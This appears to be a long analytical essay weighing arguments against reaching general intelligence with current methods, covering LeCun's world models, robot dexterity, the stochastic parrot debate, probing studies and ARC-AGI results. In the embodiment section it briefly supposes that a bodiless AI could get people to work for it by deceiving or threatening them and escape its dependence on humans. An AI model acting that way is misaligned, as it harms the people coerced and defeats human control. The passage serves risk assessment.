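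A bigger problem is that bytes do not measure useful information. At the 2024 rate, an hour of looking at a bedroom ceiling counts as 72 gigabytes, while the text of a physics textbook takes a few megabytes. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is highly compressed. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive and imagine, and that someone planning to build something out of wood hardly uses it.

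LeCun also regards redundancy as an advantage, because self-supervised learning, his preferred kind of training, works by predicting one part of the data from another. If each moment of a video were unrelated to the one before, there would be nothing to learn from it. He is right, but redundancy also means that a byte count overstates how much a child has learned from seeing, even if the redundancy made that learning possible.

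Visual data cannot be necessary for general intelligence, since children who are blind from birth develop it without any. These children do have touch, hearing and movement, so their case counts against the calculation more than against the claim that general intelligence requires a body.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta's model V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video. That is more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, yet the model still cannot do what a four-year-old does. The gap is much larger for language. *AI Learning Efficiency* generously estimates that a child hears 105 million words in four years, and LeCun's 10¹³ tokens would be about 70,000 times as many. Children clearly learn more from less data. This could be because they can act on the world, because evolution gave them a head start, or because their brains use a better learning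 method, but these figures don't show which explanation is right.

LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that this reality "could be simulated," so he does not insist on a physical body. He is arguing against learning from text alone, and a developer could provide the grounding he calls for without building a robot.

### How LeCun's alternative works

LeCun also thinks it is a mistake to predict video the way language models predict text. A language model can assign a probability to every word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible video frame. When a camera pans across a room, a model might predict that a wall and a lamp will come into view, but it cannot predict what the painting on the wall looks like. If it has to predict every pixel, it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

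In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he compares his solution to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position of every molecule. The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) is a way to train a neural network to ignore unpredictable details in a similar way:

1. A network called the encoder turns a video frame into a list of numbers, its representation.
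2. A second network, the predictor, uses the representation of what is visible to predict the representation of what is hidden or comes next.
3. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's representation of the real thing. Nothing in the training requires the system to redraw the picture, so the encoder can leave out the texture of the carpet.
4. The encoder could cheat by producing the same numbers for every frame, which would make prediction perfect and useless. Researchers call this collapse. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes two common remedies. One penalises representations that vary too little, and the other uses a slowly updated average of the encoder's past parameters.

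To control a robot, the predictor also needs to know what the robot is about to do. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, write this as:

ẑₜ₊₁ = g(z, a, s)

Here z stands for the representations of the camera images so far, a for the robot's actions, s for the position of its own parts, and ẑₜ₊₁ for the predicted representation at the next moment. The system can look several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the predictor. An operator supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf, and the encoder turns it into a representation. The system then uses the predictor to test many sequences of actions and searches for the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A network that predicts the results of actions is a world model.

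This works to some extent. With only 62 hours of robot recordings on top of the video, *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports, the system could grasp and move objects in unfamiliar settings, provided that people supplied intermediate goals. Zholus and colleagues used 6,692 hours of robot activity from 12 kinds of robot and trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their models' prediction error followed a scaling law:

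L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

As before, L is the error and C is computing power, while A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing power. The improvement carried over to a real robot arm, which got better at grasping, lifting and placing objects as the models grew. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

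Trying out many sequences of actions before each movement takes a lot of computation, according to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026). The tasks are also still simple compared with cooking a meal.

For a risk assessor, it matters that LeCun's alternative is another large neural network that runs on ordinary digital hardware and improves with scale. If it is the missing method, researchers have already found it. LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that machines would someday match humans in every domain.

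### Why hands are hard

Brooks's narrower argument in the 2025 essay concerns companies such as Figure and Tesla, which hope humanoid robots will learn to use their hands from videos of people doing chores. The companies are counting on the approach that worked for speech, images and text, which was to collect a lot of data and let a network learn from it.

Brooks replies that for speech, images and language, engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into short slices and separate its frequencies, using techniques that telephone engineers developed. The networks that transformed image recognition had a structure modelled on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models start from written words and parts of words. Nobody has a comparable technology to record, store and replay what a hand feels.

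The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long. A video of her hands would not record the sense of touch she had lost.

Some robots learn from people who operate them remotely. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who says this method lacks force feedback at the wrists, fine control of the fingers and a sense of touch. Holson guesses that the resulting precision is one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to pick up a match.

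Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound. The argument is weakest where it infers a general requirement from three past successes. Many newer vision systems, including that of Zholus and colleagues, use a more general network design with less structure borrowed from animals. The woman with numb fingertips also managed to light her match, although she had learned how with normal hands. Touch sensors are an engineering problem, and Brooks describes a promising MIT experiment in which a person's gloved hand controls a robot hand fitted with them. His argument is a good reason to expect slow progress with robot hands, but not to think that a machine needs hands to write software.

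### Robots in late 2026

Developers now commonly control robots with vision-language-action models. They take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots to turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. *Vision-Predictor-Action* describes several attempts to add JEPA to such models, so LeCun's approach and the mainstream one are no longer entirely separate.

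In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that one of these models could fold laundry in real homes and assemble boxes. Letting it learn from practice and human corrections roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. That is a large improvement, but halving a high failure rate can still leave a robot too unreliable for household use. For example, a robot that broke 10% of the dishes it handled, down from 20%, would still be unacceptable in most homes.

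In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home, even in a laboratory. The homes in company videos have wide, clear walkways and no people. He also had not seen a robot that could repeatedly help an elderly person out of bed, or wash them. Factories have used robots for sixty years, but mostly with two-fingered grippers or suction cups, because jointed fingers are not strong or durable enough.

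Driverless cars are further along. Waymo ran driverless taxis in five major American cities in 2025, and Brooks expected it to reach ten in 2026. But its cars still depend on people. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. In May 2026, Waymo pulled back from freeways after several safety incidents.

LeCun regards driving as evidence that something fundamental is missing from current AI. He told Fridman in 2024 that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and that no machine can. In July 2026, he again pointed out that no car could drive itself everywhere a person could, and that there were no domestic robots. However, the teenager also has 17 years of experience with moving objects, roads and other people, so the 20 hours leave out most of her training. A machine's learning time also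 matters less, because every car in a fleet can run a copy of the trained system. LeCun's comparison is evidence that machines learn inefficiently, which is an obstacle mainly where data are expensive, as they are in robotics.

### What a system without a body could do

AI systems without bodies struggle more with the physical world than with abstract work. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that, in the same July 2026 talk, LeCun said language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are essentially useless for data from video and industrial sensors. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly noticed decades ago that chess and calculus are easy for computers, while things that any child can do are hard. If general intelligence of any kind required a body, one would expect these systems to struggle with abstract work too. The pattern therefore fits the view that a body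 is necessary for physical work much better than the view that it is necessary for intelligence in general.

A defender of embodiment could reply that language models depend on bodies indirectly. A model has information about burns because people who touched hot pans wrote about them. That may be true, and it may explain why models have progressed so far by training on text. But it would not show that a model needs a body of its own, since the people who wrote the text already had bodies.

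Some kinds of research depend on a body more than others. Mathematics and programming can be done without one, but a chemist may rely on know-how that nobody has written down, such as how a solution looks just before it spoils. To run experiments, a system without a body would have to direct technicians or laboratory robots, and some experiments would go more slowly or fail.

If the stronger claim is true, loss of control to a generally intelligent system could happen only once robots, or perhaps simulated bodies, were good enough to learn from. Building millions of robots would take factories and years, which might give people some warning, although simulation would give much less. The resulting systems might also be more dangerous, because they could act physically without human help. Near-term risks, such as the hacking of hospital networks, would remain.

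The evidence favours the weaker claim, and if that claim is true, most of the long-term risk remains. A system without a body would depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, which would limit what it could do alone. But it could get people to do physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. It could also help remove this limit by doing robotics research.

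## Are language models stochastic parrots, and what would follow?

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because it has no contact with the things they refer to. Bender and other colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a paper a year later. Many people now use the phrase for a different claim, that language models can only remix what others have written. Only the claim about remixing predicts what models will fail to do, so only that claim could change a forecast.

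### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller start from definitions. The form of a language is the part that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the set of pairs that match each expression with the communicative intents it can convey. A communicative intent is what someone wants to get across by speaking. When a teacher says "Could you open the window?", her intent concerns a real window, and understanding her means working out that intent from her words. A language model in training receives only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which intents they convey, however much text it processes.

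They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable. It knows no English but is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Yet if somebody showed it a coconut and a rope, it could not tell which was the coconut.

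The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea how to build a catapult, but it sends praise because B often responded that way to A's news. A is satisfied because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to, and no earlier message helps it answer. A would discover the deception at this point if she survived the bear.

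The story resembles Searle's Chinese room, but Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, whereas the octopus's replies reveal that it doesn't understand. So Bender and Koller were also making a claim about performance, and the evidence since then has gone against it. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave useless replies when they asked it the bear question, but current models give sensible advice. A reader commenting on *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay on the different meanings of the phrase, points out that Bender and Koller also thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year as their paper and had trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples.

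The octopus overheard only two people, while a model's training text includes countless descriptions of bears, and of sticks and weapons by people who had handled them. These descriptions contain a lot of information about how things relate to each other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. On this theory, a model might learn some meaning from text alone, much as most people have learned what they know about quarks.

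Bender and Koller could reply that a model that answers questions about bears well still doesn't understand them, because it has no link to actual bears. That is right under their definition, but the definition then no longer predicts which questions a model will get wrong.

The argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone. Bender and Koller accepted that a system learning a programming language could get some grounding from tests that record what each program should do. Developers now routinely use such tests in reinforcement learning and train leading models on images as well as text. Even if the argument is sound, it does not apply to current methods as a whole.

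### What the 2021 paper was about

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) ask in the subtitle of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models can be too big. Most of their answer concerns harm. They cite an estimate that developing one model, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They also object to training models on huge collections of text that nobody has checked. GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in 2016, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. A model trained on such text picks up its prejudices and repeats them to other people.

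"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that researchers might be wasting effort on beating tests of language understanding with ever larger models. It also warned about the dangers of fluent text that no person wrote. Extremists could use a model to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary supporters. The paper also cited a real case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

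Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, they write, it strings together bits of language according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". They say its text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They support this with the 2020 argument and with studies in which models did worse once researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions.

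### What two of its authors say now

In her May 2026 essay *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender writes that the phrase is a description and that it "isn't an argument" or an empirical hypothesis. She also accepts that models trained on images paired with text may meet her definition of understanding in a thin way. This is consistent with the 2020 paper, since a picture of a bear is something outside language that a model can link to the word.

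In 2026, Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, published *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, she distinguishes language models from AI systems, does not count AI systems as stochastic parrots, and defends the phrase as a guard against treating machines as human. The writer Eryk Salvaggio is sympathetic to the paper and also reads it narrowly. Salvaggio (2026) argues that its sentence about a model of the world concerns what the text is grounded in, not what the model contains. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, he says he is "stepping back" from the parrot frame for systems of AI agents.

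The 2021 paper was worded less cautiously. Its claim that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the world sounds like one that an experiment could refute, and the paper offered test results as evidence that no understanding was taking place. Still, Bender is entitled to say what she means by her own phrase, and as she explains it, the phrase is not a prediction about what language models will be able to do.

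The popular version does make predictions. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, define it as the view that relatively superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a language model does. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* finds that people use the label for at least seven distinct claims. One is that models just follow statistics about which word comes after which, as older language models did. This is false. Another is that their competence is brittle and will collapse in unfamiliar situations, which researchers can test. A third is that nobody can reason without being answerable to other people for what they say. No experiment could refute this, because it concerns a model's place in society. People who hold different claims can agree that models are stochastic parrots without noticing how much else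 they disagree about.

### A board inside a network

The best-known test of the popular version uses the board game Othello. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs on the board, which a list of past moves does not show directly.

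Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy, leaving out all games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible. On sequences it had never seen, this copy chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time.

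They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network, using a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. On an untrained network, the error rate was about 26%, so the probe was not simply working out the board by itself.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. When they repeated this with boards that no legal game could produce, and which therefore could not have appeared in training, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. An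 internal board explains these results much better than patterns in the order of moves do.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board from the network. The network tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a probe that only computes weighted sums can detect this with up to 99.6% accuracy. But from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once most squares are full. Even in this simple setting, the network seems to combine a model of the world with shortcuts.

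### Larger models and less tidy worlds

Othello is simple enough that a network that processes nothing else may be bound to learn it. Larger models have to represent much more. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), researchers have found the locations of places and the dates of events encoded in Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) lists similar findings but also failures, such as losing track of a changing situation. In a 2024 study it cites, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. The network gave good directions, but its answers implied a map with streets that do not exist, and it handled detours badly.

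Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used maps that no training text can have contained, whereas a sceptic could say that a model absorbs the location of Paris from texts that mention it alongside other French cities. They assigned fruits to the points of a grid (16 in the four-by-four version) and gave the model only a list of the fruits that someone would pass on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps. They then showed the model a few pairs of fruits to illustrate "two steps to the right", and the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of another one.

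Matsutani and colleagues could tell from the model's internal activity which fruits were neighbours, so the model had built a map from the list. But earlier research in 2026 had found that models with such a map still failed the task. Adding solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, to the prompt improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. Erasing the map then did more damage to the models' answers, which shows that they were relying on it more, although the maps themselves were no better.

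These models can therefore represent a situation that nobody has described, which is evidence against the popular version of the stochastic parrot argument. But they use such representations unreliably, so a single failed test does not show that a model lacks an ability that a different prompt might have brought out.

Zimmerman and colleagues tested behaviour instead. They described the rules of invented languages in ordinary English, without examples, and chose rules that clash with the patterns of normal text. A model that could only follow those patterns should have drifted back to them. They collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of five models, counting one model twice because they ran it with and without written reasoning. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Llama,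 which they included because it had only been pretrained, showed a weaker effect. They claim only to have shown that the models do some abstraction based on meaning, which is enough to refute a claim that they do none. The models were not especially strong; GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that a match between a network's internal maps and the world doesn't prove that the network represents the world, since networks with similar internal structure can respond to different things. The editing experiments answer much of this objection, because changing the network's internal map of the board changed its moves. The paper adds that on some theories, meaning requires acting in the world, taking part in society or trying to find out what is true. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) stresses that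 models estimate which words are likely, not which statements are true, and that the results merely resemble reasoning. Both papers may be right about meaning and reasoning, but we can't predict from either argument which tasks a model will fail.

### What this means for a forecast

Suppose that Bender's description is correct, and that no communicative intent or meaning, in her sense, lies behind a language model's text. It would be correct in a future where language models do most office work by 2036, and equally correct in one where they do not. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here, the "observation" is that the description is true:

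P(description true | AGI by 2036) / P(description true | no AGI by 2036) = 1

Updating a forecast means multiplying the odds by this ratio. Somebody who put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 40% before accepting the description should still put it at 40% afterwards. By the same reasoning, no achievement by a language model, however impressive, can refute Bender's description.

The description doesn't imply that a system trained to predict words can do nothing more, though people often add that prediction. As *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains, once a model has tools, predicting the next word becomes a way of choosing actions. If the predicted words are a command to delete a file, and the surrounding program runs it, the file is deleted. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) also objects that the phrase described models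 straight out of pretraining, which are nothing like the ones people use today.

The popular version matters to forecasts because it made testable predictions. If models had never followed a rule that contradicted their training text, or built a map that the text did not contain, that would have been strong evidence against the scaling view. They have done both, and have since produced new mathematics. Anybody whose long timeline rested on the popular version should shorten it, but the experiments described here justify only a small change, because finding a fruit on a grid is much simpler than running a company. These results don't refute the claim that models are brittle in unfamiliar situations, but that claim needs its own evidence, since it has little to do with whether a model refers to meaning.

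### Fluent text and misplaced trust

The "stochastic parrot" description is more useful for near-term risks. People automatically look for an intention behind fluent text, because until recently there nearly always was one. Someone who writes a clear paragraph about drug interactions has usually studied the subject and may lose her job if she gets it wrong. A language model can produce an equally clear paragraph that is wrong, and it faces no such consequence. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) argues that describing these systems in human terms hides their limitations. A hospital could measure how often nurses accept wrong advice from a chatbot, and whether they catch more errors when it cites its sources. Harms like these need attention whether or not talk of catastrophe distracts from them.

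The parrot image can also mislead people in the other direction. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that people who think of language models as parrots may underestimate them, which would leave those people more exposed to the risks and could weaken public demand for regulation. For example, a pensioner who has heard that chatbots only repeat things may not suspect that one wrote the message from her "grandson" that mentions her street and her dog and asks for money.

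## Can current methods solve problems unlike their training data?

Many people who call language models parrots expect them to fail in unfamiliar situations. This argument yields more testable predictions than any other argument that current methods cannot reach general intelligence, and researchers have been testing it for decades. If it is right, current methods could produce systems that pass every exam but fail at any job that keeps changing.

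### Interpolation and extrapolation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are good at interpolation (handling cases that lie among their training examples) but bad at extrapolation (handling cases that lie outside them).

In 1998 he illustrated this by training a small network to copy binary numbers. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The network could then copy even numbers it had never seen, but when the input was 1111, it answered 1110. Most people who see the same examples assume the rule is to copy every digit.

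The network failed because training adjusts each connection in proportion to the activity of the input that feeds it. The last digit was always 0 in the training examples, so the connections leading from it never changed, and the network learned to end every answer with 0. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, as in algebra. Someone who has grasped "output = x" can apply it to any x. Conventional computer programs have variables, and Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with such symbolic techniques.

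Extrapolation is harder to define for a large model. In 2021, Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun used a geometric definition, under which a network interpolates only if the new case falls inside the region enclosed by the training examples. New cases nearly always fall inside that region when each example is a single number, but almost never when each consists of hundreds of numbers, as a photograph does, because the amount of data needed to enclose a new case grows exponentially with the count of numbers per example. By this definition, a network that recognises a new photograph of a cat is almost always extrapolating.

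Marcus means, more loosely, that the new problem differs in kind from the old ones. But there is no agreed way to measure such a difference, so a sceptic can always dismiss a success as interpolation after the fact. A fair test has to specify in advance what counts as new.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, tried to do this in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without the technical detail, his formula is roughly:

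intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system has before it starts the task, and experience is the practice it then gets. Generalising is harder when the practice helps less with the situations in the test. Suppose two people who know equally little about a card game both become good at it, one after ten rounds and the other after 10,000. The faster learner is much more intelligent under Chollet's definition, although they now play equally well.

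A risk assessor mostly cares about a system's skills, since a system that needed 10,000 attempts to learn to break into banks can still break into them. How efficiently it learns matters when attempts are scarce. For example, a system couldn't practice taking over a country's electricity grid 10,000 times without a very good simulation of the grid.

### Accumulating errors

LeCun has a mathematical argument that language models will fail at anything long, familiar or not. He has presented it in talks since 2023. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each step has a probability e of going fatally wrong, the probability that a chain of n steps succeeds is:

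P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, which would make a month's work on a software project practically impossible.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that no later step can repair an earlier one. This last assumption fails when a system can check its work. Suppose that after each step a check catches a mistake with probability c, never rejects a correct step, and sends the system back to try again. The chance that a wrong step gets through is then:

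e′ = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

If e is 1% and the check catches 99% of mistakes, e′ is about 0.01%, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time. The retries add about 1% to the work. If the check catches 90% of mistakes, the success rate is 36%. If it catches none, the formula reduces to LeCun's.

In practice, a model that reviews its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it, and may repeat it on a second try. Running a program or using a proof checker provides a check that doesn't share the model's blind spots. Some steps, such as sending an email or transferring money, cannot be undone. LeCun's formula is therefore a reasonable warning about long chains of unchecked, irreversible actions, but it doesn't show that language models cannot do long tasks.

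### Two experiments from Apple

In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, a test of whether models understand school arithmetic or have memorised the questions. They turned 100 questions from a popular collection of word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was small for the best models, under one percentage point for GPT-4o, but much larger for several weaker ones.

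Scores also varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But chance alone produces some variation. For a model that gets 80% of such questions right on average, the standard deviation would be four points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most damaging result when they added a sentence to maths problems that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, though o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, lost only 17.5%. The study did not test people, and pupils are also known to use every number in a question because teachers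 rarely include useless ones. Still, a competent adult would seldom make this mistake, so the models had a real weakness, though it was already shrinking in the newest kind of model.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose length they could control, such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 moves and ten take 1,023. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached this size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving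 them the correct procedure made little difference.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that some of the longest solutions would not fit in the space the models had for an answer. Shojaee and colleagues had also marked models as failing when they did not solve a river-crossing puzzle with six or more pairs of people, which is impossible. When Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, they succeeded.

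His objection about space does not explain failures at ten discs, since a list of 1,023 moves would have fitted. Accumulated errors might explain them. If a model gets 0.5% of moves wrong, it solves seven discs 53% of the time and ten discs 0.6% of the time, which looks like a collapse even though its reliability on each move is unchanged. Accumulated errors do not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the harder puzzles.

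In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small, cheap language model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They asked the model for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. If the model is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. Because they told the model what procedure to follow, the result shows that a language model can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can invent one.

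### Puzzles designed to be new

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles draw only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

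Pretraining alone barely helped models solve these puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), even the latest models do poorly on them if they have only been pretrained. Sceptics were right about this, and progress came from other techniques. The winner of a 2020 contest got about 20% right with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. During the 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024), helped by test-time training, which briefly retrains a network on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation.

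ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. Within a year, its designers had concluded that developers' models were overfitting to both tests, learning the peculiarities of this type of puzzle rather than general reasoning. ARC puzzles represent colours by numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The designers' best clue was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours in its reasoning, even though the prompt did not mention ARC or explain the code. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions that pass a check, which leaves little new in the real test.

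ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, has a handful of possible actions, and has to discover what they do and what the goal is. Later levels combine what earlier levels taught. The designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave the private games mostly different mechanics from the public ones. For each level, the score is roughly:

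score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where a person took ten gets 1% for the level, so trying everything at random earns a low score. The person's figure comes from the middle of the range among testers who finished the level. The claim that humans can solve all the games means only that at least two of ten testers finished each one, so an average person might well fail some of them.

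When the benchmark launched, the best model scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% on 2 September and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

| Test | Released | Early best score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
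| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (at launch) | 100% |

Part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around the models. When the benchmark launched, a model kept only its written reply from one turn to the next and lost the rest of its reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history once that grew too long. It finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with a similar arrangement but 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

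The higher figure seems to be the fairer measure of what these systems can do. Letting the model keep its reasoning gives it no hints about the game, and human players also remember their recent thoughts. Handwritten strategies, by contrast, can be specific to one game. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a game and left it at zero on another.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, and outsiders can't easily rule this out. But a model that had only memorised game mechanics should have struggled with private games that use different ones. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

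This result partly supports Marcus's argument and partly counts against it. The model handled new situations by using something very like variables and rules, which he said a mind must use. But it produced them itself, as text, after training by the methods he considers insufficient.

Not every model can do this. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on one kind of novel problem is evidently weak evidence of ability on another, so GPT-6.2's 100% is not proof that it can handle every kind of problem.

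### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are new in a way that no designed test can be, because nobody knew the answers when the model was trained. In November 2025, the essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field after trillions of words of output. A year later, the premise of that question is no longer true.

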